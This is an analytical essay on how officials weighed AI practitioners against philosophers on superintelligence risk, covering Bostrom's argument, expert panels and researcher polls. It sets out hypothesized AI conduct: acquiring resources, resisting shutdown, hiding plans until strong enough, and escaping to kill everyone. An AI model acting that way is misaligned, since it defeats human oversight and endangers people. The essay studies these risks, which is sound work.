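# Why officials deferred to AI practitioners over philosophers and futurists on superintelligence risk

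## The superintelligence argument and the people on each side

In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, a committee of United States officials, published a White House report called *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It agreed with the "current consensus of the private-sector expert community" that human-level artificial intelligence (AI) was at least decades away. This was typical of governments between about 2009 and 2022, when officials who had to take a position on machines far more intelligent than people mostly adopted the view of those who build AI systems. The best-known people who thought such machines dangerous included a philosopher, several physicists and a self-taught theorist, and officials tended to treat them as speculators, futurists or dealers in science fiction. Some officials, however, heard philosophers and took them seriously.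 Whether the others judged well depends on what the superintelligence argument claims and who is able to assess it.

An AI practitioner, or builder, researches or builds working AI systems in a university or a company. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the White House committee called "General AI", is a system about as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is a machine intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. To defer to a group is to adopt its conclusion because of who its members are, without judging the argument oneself.

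### The argument in five steps

Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traced the idea of superintelligence to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do". Turing added that even if people kept the machine subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, they ought to feel humbled as a species.

The statistician I. J. Good, who worked at Oxford and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory, turned the worry into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. A flyingpenguin blog post, *Good 1964*, reprints the central passage. The version that officials encountered in the 2010s is largely the work of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. He supplied two philosophical premises about goals in *The Superintelligent Will*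 (2012) and set out the whole argument in a book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

1. Machines may come to exceed human ability in almost every domain. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Whether anyone can build such a thing is an empirical question, and so is the date.

2. Such machines may then improve themselves. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats people at every such activity will also beat them at designing its successors. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems, each faster than the last. In an earlier piece Good (1962) had sketched the ladder: build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, then a baby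 Newton. After that, educate the machine, teach it how it works and ask it for a better design. That such a machine would be the better designer follows from the definition. That the improvements would come quickly and keep coming does not follow. This is an empirical claim about whether each gain in ability outruns the difficulty of making the next one.

3. High ability can go with almost any goal. Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends, and that skill can serve any end at all: a superintelligence might care about nothing except producing more decimals of pi. One could object that a fully rational being would grasp moral truths and feel moved to act on them. Bostrom allows that this may hold for rationality in some richer sense, but a machine could lack that kind of rationality and still be extremely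 good at getting what it aims for. The thesis is conceptual, a claim about which combinations are possible.

4. Most goals give a machine reasons to gain resources and to resist a shutdown. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, for which he credits two pioneering papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. A machine that wants decimals of pi will compute more of them if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has more matter and energy to turn into computers. People might try to stop it, which makes them a threat, and their bodies are also usable matter. Bostrom added in the book that a machine too weak to prevail might hide its plans until it had grown strong enough. The reasoning is conceptual as far as it concerns an agent that plans well towards a lasting goal. Whether real AI systems will be agents of that sort is an empirical matter.

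5. So people must solve the problem of control beforehand. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the "last invention that man need ever make", with the proviso that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it. In the 2014 book, humanity's one advantage is that it gets to make the first move, and Bostrom asks how it might set the initial conditions so as to survive an intelligence explosion. Two different things support this step. One is an empirical guess that control will take a long time to work out and that nobody can add it afterwards. The other is a judgment of value, about how much present effort a threat to everyone's future deserves when nobody knows its probability.

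Good reached a hopeful conclusion, opening his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Bostrom drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar premises.

None of the five steps specifies a date. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, made this point in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He wrote that he and Bostrom both tended to expect human-level machines later than AI scientists did. They wanted research to start at once because they thought it would need several decades, as managing climate change does. A reader could therefore fully accept the White House's "not for decades" and still accept the argument.

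Muehlhauser feared that a machine would cause harm as a side effect of using all available resources to pursue its goal. The argument does not require malice, and he dismissed the idea of a machine that wakes up and turns on its makers.

The argument is vulnerable where it moves from what is possible to what is likely. Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility and does not show how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), from the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, observed that he assumes programmers could give such a system stable, overwhelming final goals, and that he relies on this assumption when he answers objections. The argument justifies public spending only if builders would also probably fail to install a safe goal. Bostrom did say that a superintelligence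 devoted to decimals of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare, but that is an engineering claim, which builders can legitimately contest.

Bostrom also qualified the convergence thesis. An agent may have reason to change its own goals, for instance so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent surrounded by rivals of equal power may find nothing left to acquire, and Bostrom conceded that nobody yet understood such strategic cases well. Muehlhauser wrote that the points about goals and resources do not by themselves establish a serious existential threat, because a few more decades of research might make the safety problem look less daunting, or governments might deal with it as they dealt with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

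AI practitioners' views deserve the most weight on what present methods can do and how a system comes to have goals, but their training gives them no special advantage in judging whether intelligence and benevolence must go together. The public and its representatives should decide how much a society should give up to avert an unlikely catastrophe, whoever advises them.

### Who made the argument

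Few of the people who carried the argument to the public built AI systems for a living. Bostrom held a chair in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and directed the Future of Humanity Institute there, according to the university's page for *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014). *Machine Smart*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, placed Bostrom's book on superintelligence after a long line of science fiction and remarked, "Now philosophers have their turn." The review also noted his background in physics and computational neuroscience, so "philosopher" does not fully describe him. Brundage (2015), writing in *Futures*, judged the book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature on the subject.

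Eliezer Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser's colleague at MIRI, was self-taught and held no university post. Most of the others came from physics and astronomy. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) traced the subject through the British press and found that Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, was prominent from 2012. That year Rees set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies. In May 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek signed an article in *The Independent* warning against dismissing highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction". The entrepreneur Elon Musk wrote the same year that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and from 2015 his name appeared increasingly often beside those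 of Rees and Bostrom.

Officials placed the practitioners on the other side. The White House committee said "many researchers" held a "more positive view", in which intelligent systems work as helpers and teammates of people and are designed to operate safely.

This division into worried outsiders and calm builders is roughly right for the period, but Stuart Russell is an important exception. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author with Peter Norvig of the standard AI textbook, was the fourth signatory of the article in *The Independent*. Muehlhauser quoted his statement of the core argument, which is that the goals people give a machine may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to continue existing and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. The White House committee took a classification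 of AI systems from Russell's textbook, but two pages later it attributed the recent airing of fears about superintelligence to "some influential industry leaders" and did not mention him.

Russell is not the only person who does not fit the division between practitioners on one side and philosophers and futurists on the other. Turing helped to found computer science, Good worked at a computer laboratory, and Omohundro is a computer scientist. Nigel Shadbolt, an AI researcher, warned in January 2015 that simple programs running at great scale could themselves become an existential risk, even without superintelligence. These few examples do not show that practitioners as a group were worried, or even much divided, but they do mean that counting the professions on each side is no substitute for assessing the argument.

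### Boundary work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for the way scientists set their authority apart from that of others, by attributing selected qualities to science so that some rival activity falls outside it. Philosophers had long searched for the feature that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper, for example, proposed that a theory is scientific only if observation could refute it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) set that search aside and studied how scientists draw the line in practice, when they speak to the public and to politicians.

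It takes three forms, depending on the profession's goal. A profession that wants to expand its authority into areas claimed by others emphasizes how it differs from them. One that wants to keep authority and resources to itself expels rivals, using labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur". One that wants to protect its autonomy blames outsiders for harmful consequences.

Gieryn's example of expulsion comes from Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century. Phrenologists, led there by George Combe, held that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty and that bumps on the skull reveal the organs' sizes. The public regarded Combe as a man of science, and anatomists at the city's medical school tried to end that reputation. Critics said his theory was too vague to test. When the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments that contradicted Combe on the cerebellum, Combe answered that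 phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Hamilton also challenged him to produce "a single practical anatomist" willing to stake his reputation on the theory. Combe replied that the experts could not judge fairly, since most had already declared their contempt, and he invited the public to observe nature for themselves. Edinburgh University denied him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Physiological psychologists later adopted some phrenological ideas but did not accept the phrenologists as scientists.

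The anatomists had professional reasons to want Combe out, because he threatened the university's division of labour and their standing as judges. They also had good scientific reasons, since phrenology was false. People who do boundary work can therefore still be right, and finding it in the AI profession would not vindicate Bostrom. Gieryn thought that scientists choose among true descriptions of their work and that their interests guide the choice, but he did not accuse them of bad faith. Science is both empirical and theoretical, for example, and the physicist John Tyndall presented it as empirical when his opponents were clergymen and as theoretical when they were engineers.

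The concept needs a test before anyone applies it to superintelligence, because otherwise every disagreement between a builder and a philosopher would qualify. People who simply judge an argument weak identify a step and give a reason to doubt it. The White House committee did this in a footnote, calling explosive growth in intelligence far from certain and suggesting that machines might keep improving gradually even after they passed the human level. A builder who explains why current methods do not produce systems with fixed goals is doing the same kind of thing, as is an official who accepts the danger but argues that nearer harms deserve the money.

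In boundary work, the stated reason for dismissing a claim concerns the speaker or the genre, for example that the speaker is a philosopher or has never built a system, or that the idea belongs in films. Good met the complaint about genre in the 1960s and replied that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". Another sign is an uneven standard of evidence. A panel might demand evidence from a philosopher about machines that do not yet exist, then accept a builder's reassurance about the same machines without any. The profession would also have to gain something that Gieryn's three forms of boundary work describe, such as a say over long-range forecasts and ethics, sole standing as the government's adviser, or freedom from regulation. If officials listened to builders because builders know how AI works, Russell's warning should have carried weight with them, and a panel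 that ignored it needed some further reason.

Officials can defer to practitioners who have done no boundary work, because the people who build AI are the obvious ones to ask about it. In one well-documented dispute over how to light Britain's lighthouses, the government followed the engineers, who already held high civil authority, over Tyndall, who resigned in protest. Outsiders do not always feel shut out, though. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), MIRI called the White House report "very promising" because the committee had also recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

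## How AI researchers drew the line between experts and outsiders, 2009 to 2017

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest scientific society, asked a panel of colleagues to consider the long-term future of AI. The panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. In 2016 a Stanford University study with several of the same members found that AI posed no imminent threat, and US officials later drew on the work of both groups. In the years between, individual researchers began to answer Hawking, Musk and Bostrom in public, less politely than either group did.

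### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Horvitz chaired the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The 25 members listed by AAAI included Sebastian Thrun, who had worked on self-driving cars, and the machine learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng. Almost all were computer scientists. Margaret Boden, who also worked in philosophy and psychology, was the closest to an exception. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro were not members.

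Under its terms of reference, the panel was to respond to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and to separate the "myths and potential realities" of those concerns. The terms mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and the "singularity" of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author who thought that machine intelligence would cause an unstoppable transformation. They also mentioned popular films and Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics.

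In the interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), explained why the society had convened it when it did. Some panelists believed that non-experts felt a growing urgency about AI, and the chairs pointed to *The Singularity Is Near*, a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which was being made into a film. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The chairs liked the symbolism but thought the situations very different. The biologists had faced fast-moving developments and had recently observed a moratorium, while AI scientists openly called their progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

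The panel as a whole was "skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors" and doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, a singularity or any large-scale loss of control. One of its three subgroups, which dealt with pace and control, proposed that AI scientists tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explain why they felt comfortable, and direct attention to nearer problems that people could act on.

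Horvitz and Selman did not explain why scientists felt comfortable. The closest they came to giving a reason was their remark about disappointing progress, which they made while comparing AI with genetics. A final report was supposed to follow, but AAAI's page for the study has only the interim report, some briefing slides and a link to a newspaper article.

This looks much like boundary work, because the published objection is to a genre and its writers. The chairs named two authors, Kurzweil and Asimov, and left out I. J. Good, although he appears in the terms of reference. They also treated Kurzweil's utopia and the fear of losing control as two versions of the same "radical" outlook, although someone could easily have good reasons to doubt only one of them.

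But the panel wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that researchers could work out how likely one was. These requests suggest that the profession had motives beyond excluding a rival. It is odd, though, to propose telling the public that an intelligence explosion is unlikely while calling for research into how likely it is.

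About five years later, Selman looked back on the panel in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that the panel's members had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings, which "came from outside AI," too alarmist. He reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. Selman noted that the field had not predicted that neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned, would work once they had several orders of magnitude more computing power and data.

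Better machine vision does not show that an intelligence explosion is coming. But if the panel's reassurance in 2009 depended on slow progress, it relied on a forecast that Selman, the panel's co-chair, came to think was wrong. He still saw no consensus about what to do, and favoured building safeguards into AI systems, an idea he credited to Russell.

### Stanford's report of 2016

The AAAI study gave Horvitz the idea for a much longer one. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the memo that framed the Stanford project, he proposed that a new panel examine AI and its effects every five years for a century. Loss of control was one of his 18 suggested topics, and he treated it much more openly than the AAAI panel had. He asked whether "dystopic outcomes" were possible, how they might come about and what research would help.

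Horvitz also worried that public fear of machines might slow or shut down research that would benefit humanity, and he wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". He expected the harm from delays, for instance in bringing AI into hospitals, to keep outweighing the concerns that some people had voiced. Gieryn's account of boundary work includes scientists protecting their autonomy, which Horvitz had an interest in doing. His point about delays was also fair, since delaying a useful medical system can kill people.

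*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) was the project's first report. Thirteen of its 17 authors worked in AI, robotics or related areas of computer science. Some of them worked at companies, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks of Rethink Robotics and Ece Kamar of Microsoft. The other four were the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the legal scholar Ryan Calo, AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, and William Press, a computational scientist who trained in astrophysics. None was a philosopher by profession. Five of the 17 had served on the AAAI panel: Peter Stone (who chaired the new panel), Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Milind Tambe.

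The organisers had wanted a broader panel. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, explained that they had expected several years to recruit people from the social sciences and humanities. AI entered daily life so quickly that they shortened the schedule, and the panel was less diverse by field and geography than they thought ideal. Barbara Grosz, who had also taken part in the 2008–09 study, chaired the committee that oversaw the project.

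That committee asked the panel about the next 15 years of life in North American cities. The panel covered eight areas, including transport, healthcare and employment. It also wrote a sentence about humanity as a whole, which AI100 (2016), the Stanford project, put on a slide about "Rise of the Machines". Contrary to the "more fantastic predictions" in the press, the panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It added that nobody had developed machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to do so soon.

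The remark about goals is relevant to the fourth step of the superintelligence argument, which concerns agents that pursue a lasting goal. If no such agents exist or are on the way, a government doesn't need to deal with them this year. But Bostrom and Muehlhauser had argued for starting early because the work would take a long time, and had not said that the threat was imminent. An official who read the Stanford sentence as an answer to them would have misunderstood it.

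Grosz and Stone also wrote that the authors had deliberately given little weight to positions they considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, because they wanted a sober assessment "by the people at the heart of technological developments in AI". This is reasonable for a report on transport and health care. But it is close to circular as a way of finding out whether a catastrophe is possible, since the authors had to decide which positions were excessive before weighing them.

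Grosz and Stone gave a technical reason for doubting that general AI was near. They argued that driving a car and folding laundry make very different demands and need different algorithms, although people assume that a machine able to do one should be able to do the other, as a person can. Every application took years of specialised work, and they concluded that a general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". An engineer is well placed to make this argument, and in 2018 it described most commercial AI accurately. It is relevant to when general AI might arrive, but much less to what would happen afterwards.

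The report shaped workshops held by the White House science office and the resulting documents, and Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak at the launch of a national AI strategy. The report also warned officials that "poorly informed regulation that stifles innovation would be a tragic mistake".

### What the public objections answered

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. In July 2017 Musk urged American state governors to regulate AI before it was too late. Brooks told the news site TechCrunch that the people who called AI an existential threat, among them Hawking and Rees, "don't work in AI themselves". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" the same month, and Musk replied that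 Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

Brooks's remark is the clearest case of an objection to the speaker. He supported it by saying that people who work in AI know how hard it is to get anything working as a product, which is evidence about how soon the first step might come true. But his generalisation about who was worried was false, because Russell had been warning about the danger for three years and Selman had reported that many colleagues were changing their minds.

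Objections of this kind continued after 2017. Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), collects researchers' replies to Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who published a worried article about AI in 2018. Etzioni asked whether Kissinger would like to hear his thoughts about the Vietnam War. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested that people accustomed to power worried about robots taking over because taking over was their own job. He added that the desire to take over was "somewhat inversely correlated with intelligence". This last remark is closer to an argument than the others, but it does not address Bostrom's convergence thesis, which does not depend on a desire to dominate.

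The AAAI panel more or less called the subject science fiction, which didn't address any step of the argument. Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars was better, because it answered the fifth step, the claim that people must solve the problem of control beforehand. He allowed that killer robots might appear in the far future but denied that anyone could usefully work on them now. The comparison holds only if people would have enough warning. Settlers on Mars would have generations to notice overcrowding and respond, but an intelligence explosion, if one happened, might not give people that time.

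Brooks argued that there would be warning. In a passage that Schneier (2023) quotes in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he predicted that "somewhat less intelligent and belligerent machines" would arrive long before the dangerous ones, and before those the merely grumpy and annoying ones. If he was right, people would meet the problem in mild forms and learn from them. This counters both the second step, about the speed of improvement, and the fifth. Bostrom's point about machines that hide their plans is a reply to Brooks, but it requires machines to become skilled at hiding before they become noticeably bad. Builders can produce evidence about which happens first, and that evidence doesn't depend on anyone's credentials.

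Some researchers pointed out that hardly anyone in the field worked on general intelligence. Grosz and Stone made a version of this point when they contrasted specialised AI, the focus of most research and business, with the general-purpose AI found in fiction. The size of a research programme is some evidence of how soon it will succeed, but very little evidence of what will happen afterwards. It is unreliable even for predicting timing, because neural networks had fallen out of favour with many researchers before they transformed the field.

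The remaining complaint was that superintelligence draws attention away from present harms, which were real. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that facial analysis systems worked poorly on people with darker skin, especially women. Galanos describes how Margaret Mitchell, who led work on ethical AI at Google, turned from discussing existential threats to problems like these. A person can accept all the factual claims in the superintelligence argument and still think that such problems deserve the money first. The complaint is therefore only about the value judgment in the fifth step, on which AI practitioners have no special authority. It also depends on the claim that concern for one danger reduces concern for the other, and its supporters seldom gave evidence for this.

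Zuckerberg's objection was also about priorities. He thought opposing AI meant opposing safer cars and better diagnosis. He ran a company that employed AI researchers, so Brooks's complaint about people who do not work in AI would have applied to him almost as much as to Musk.

The worried side also described its opponents when it could have answered them. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy classified the sceptics, compared them with sceptics about other scientific findings and proposed ways to reduce their number among AI researchers. This was therefore a dispute inside the profession. The comparison holds only if the risk is an established finding, which the sceptics deny. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe had a stronger complaint in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They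 objected that Etzioni had answered Bostrom's survey of researchers with a survey of his own but had not addressed the reasoning that made Bostrom's book influential.

### Who influenced governments?

Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, thought the outsiders had received too much attention. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) compiled a chronology of public warnings about AI from 2014 to 2018 and traced their effect on policy documents in the EU, the UK and the United States. The warnings came from scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs who were undeniably expert in their own fields but had questionable knowledge of AI. Galanos called them "expanding experts". People who understood AI were largely absent from the debate. Galanos recommended bringing AI experts into policymaking and studying how the famous commentators were connected to the new institutes researching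 the future and its risks.

In the later thesis, Galanos defines AI specialists as the people who write, program and calibrate the systems, and finds that they seldom took part in public arguments about what the systems would do. Non-specialists made both the utopian and the catastrophic predictions. Bostrom had ties to four institutes concerned with the future or existential risk, and Galanos suggested that "future" had become a kind of academic currency. Kissinger's article shows how an author's prestige can win officials' attention. Researchers mocked the article among themselves, but the US defense secretary considered its argument and Scotland's first minister recommended it to her followers.

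If Galanos is right, governments deferred too much to outsiders and too little to the people building AI. The evidence supports part of this. Hawking and Musk did much to get superintelligence into official documents, though the thesis acknowledges that Russell, a specialist, supported Hawking. But raising the subject did not determine what officials concluded about it, and the White House committee adopted the calmer view. Experts also do not seem to have been absent from Washington in 2016, when a panel made up mostly of AI researchers was helping to shape the government's workshops. Galanos seems right about who raised the alarm but is less convincing about whose judgment prevailed.

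David Krueger, who worked in a machine learning laboratory during these years, recalled in *Facing AI extinction* (New Scientist, April 2023) that before 2012 he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. He knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons for not worrying about it. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several cycles of hype had ended in disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and turned to narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction, though in his experience the researchers themselves often did not know the arguments.

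Krueger gave an example of an argument they should have considered. Many people might release an AI system that had a 99 per cent chance of making them rich and powerful and a 1 per cent chance of escaping and killing everyone. An AI could therefore be very dangerous even if people usually control it. Krueger thought this concern was easy to dismiss because no safe experiment can settle whether such a system would really kill everyone.

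Krueger is only one witness, and he has a stake in the matter. The University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023) lists him as an affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But people with less of a stake, such as Selman in his slides, support some of what he remembers. Galanos interviewed 25 British AI specialists between 2017 and 2019, and they said that hype could damage their research by making people expect or fear too much. Many admitted to exaggerating a little when they applied for funds. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos connected some researchers' hostility to existential risk with their memory of "AI winters", when disappointed funders withdrew.

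Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with basic concepts of AI safety. Their unfamiliarity may have made them confident, or they may have found the subject unpromising and never read about it. Field also surveyed experts long after the dispute of 2014–2017, when those who were worried had had years to explain their concerns. Even so, officials who deferred to builders were relying on them to have examined the argument for superintelligence risk, and the AAAI and Stanford reports show little sign that the panels examined more than its first two steps.

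### The AAAI panel of 2025

Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher and AAAI's president, led another presidential panel on the future of the field, which reported in March 2025. The panelists were again experienced AI researchers, but this time they also polled the wider research community. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, about 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

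By then the report had a chapter on AGI, so the society no longer left the subject to futurists. The poll was about the builders' own methods, on which their opinion is worth most. It covered only one route to the first step of the argument, using the methods of early 2025, so a respondent could doubt that route and still fear what a different method might produce. The panel also published the size of the majority, and therefore of the minority. The "overall skepticism" that Horvitz and Selman reported in 2009 doesn't show how many people disagreed.

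## Two polls of AI researchers used on opposite sides

Officials who want to defer to AI practitioners need to know what they think, and by late 2016 there were two polls they could consult. Bostrom had co-written one, which his defenders cited as evidence that leading researchers saw a real danger. Oren Etzioni, who had served on both the AAAI and the Stanford panels, ran the other and presented it as proof that few of them did. The results of the two polls were much more similar than either side made them sound.

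### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to find out how expert opinion on superintelligence actually divided. Vincent Müller, a philosopher, worked with Bostrom at Oxford. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to four groups:

- people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki in 2011, most of whom did no technical work
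- people who had attended two conferences on AGI and its risks in Oxford in December 2012, which Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all of them published researchers
- the 100 living authors with the most citations in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine

Müller and Bostrom avoided familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence", which they thought would link the survey to particular camps. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability of such a machine. They later thought that they should have defined "most", since most professions are not necessarily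 the professions most people work in.

In the table, the years and the chance of superintelligence are medians, while the last two columns are averages.

| Group | Replies | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years afterwards | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Chance of an extremely bad outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% | 18% |
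| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% | 18% |

Each respondent divided 100 points among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The 31 per cent in the bottom row is the average given to the two bad outcomes combined, not the share of experts who expected a bad outcome. The two good outcomes together got 52 on average. Müller and Bostrom reported the 31 per cent as a judgment about superintelligence, although their question was about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence. The survey's results page at PT-AI has different figures for the outcomes, but they add up to 110 per cent, so the paper's figures are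 the ones to use.

The bottom row doesn't reliably show what builders thought. About two thirds of the replies came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and these respondents saw much more danger than the others. Müller and Bostrom described this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. But by their own account the vast majority of people at the AGI conferences did technical work, so many of the worried respondents were builders too. They differed from the other builders in being committed to general intelligence as a research goal, which may have led them to think harder about the consequences or to exaggerate what they were working on.

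For an official looking for the views of leading practitioners, the row for the most-cited authors is the most useful. They were senior and worked mostly on technical AI, and Müller and Bostrom assumed that most of them had never heard of the two organisers. On average, they gave the good outcomes a 60 per cent chance and existential catastrophe 8 per cent. These optimistic figures are hardly a reason to ignore the subject, since few governments would license a power station whose designers gave it an 8 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The 8 per cent is an average from only 29 people, though, and a few very worried ones could have raised it a good deal. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a summary by a group that runs its own surveys of AI researchers, mistakenly repeats the combined medians in this row, giving the most-cited authors' even-odds date as 2040 instead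 of 2050.

#### Who replied

The invitation told researchers that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book on superintelligence. It urged them to answer "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had given a keynote at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and said that talk of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of the failure of all work in AI.

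If others threw the invitation away for the same reason, the survey missed the people most doubtful about the idea. Müller and Bostrom tested this by pressing 28 people who had not replied, and three then answered. Two, from the most-cited authors, expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group had. The third, from the philosophy conference, put the 50 per cent date 55 years later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry about bias but admitted that the sample was too small to settle the matter, and 25 of the 28 still had not answered.

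Some doubters did reply, but Müller and Bostrom reported their "never" answers separately and left them out of the medians, which also made the dates slightly earlier. Respondents could tick "never" in place of a year for each probability, and seven did so at the 50 per cent level and 28 at the 90 per cent level. By contrast, when the organisers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College asked when machines would be able to simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence", 41 per cent of 123 participants answered "never". The audiences and the questions both differed, and a machine could do most jobs without simulating every aspect of a human mind.

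Bostrom had an obvious interest in the result, and he and Müller chose whom to ask. But they published their questions, the figures for each group and the raw data, so a reader who distrusts the bottom row can use another. They also said that they wanted to gauge opinion, not make well-founded predictions. They were less careful when they concluded that experts thought superintelligence likely "in a few decades". The most-cited authors did not expect with any confidence that the machine preceding it would arrive before 2050, and they gave superintelligence only an even chance of following within 30 years.

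A poll before Bostrom's had also found computer scientists divided. Müller and Bostrom cite this poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Of those who answered a question about intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk "negligible" and most of the others called it "substantial".

### Etzioni's poll

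Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought that Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 AAAI sent a single anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers whom the society had honoured for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them replied, or 41 per cent. The question attributed to Bostrom's book a definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The Fellows answered as follows:

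- in the next 10 years: 0 per cent
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5 per cent (6 people)
- in more than 25 years: 67.5 per cent (54 people)
- never: 25 per cent (20 people)

Etzioni's poll was a better sample of established AI practitioners than Müller and Bostrom's. It had 80 replies, against 29 from the most-cited authors in theirs, and a higher response rate. Unlike them, Etzioni did not draw respondents from his own conferences. But his question named Bostrom, which may have influenced Fellows who already had an opinion of him.

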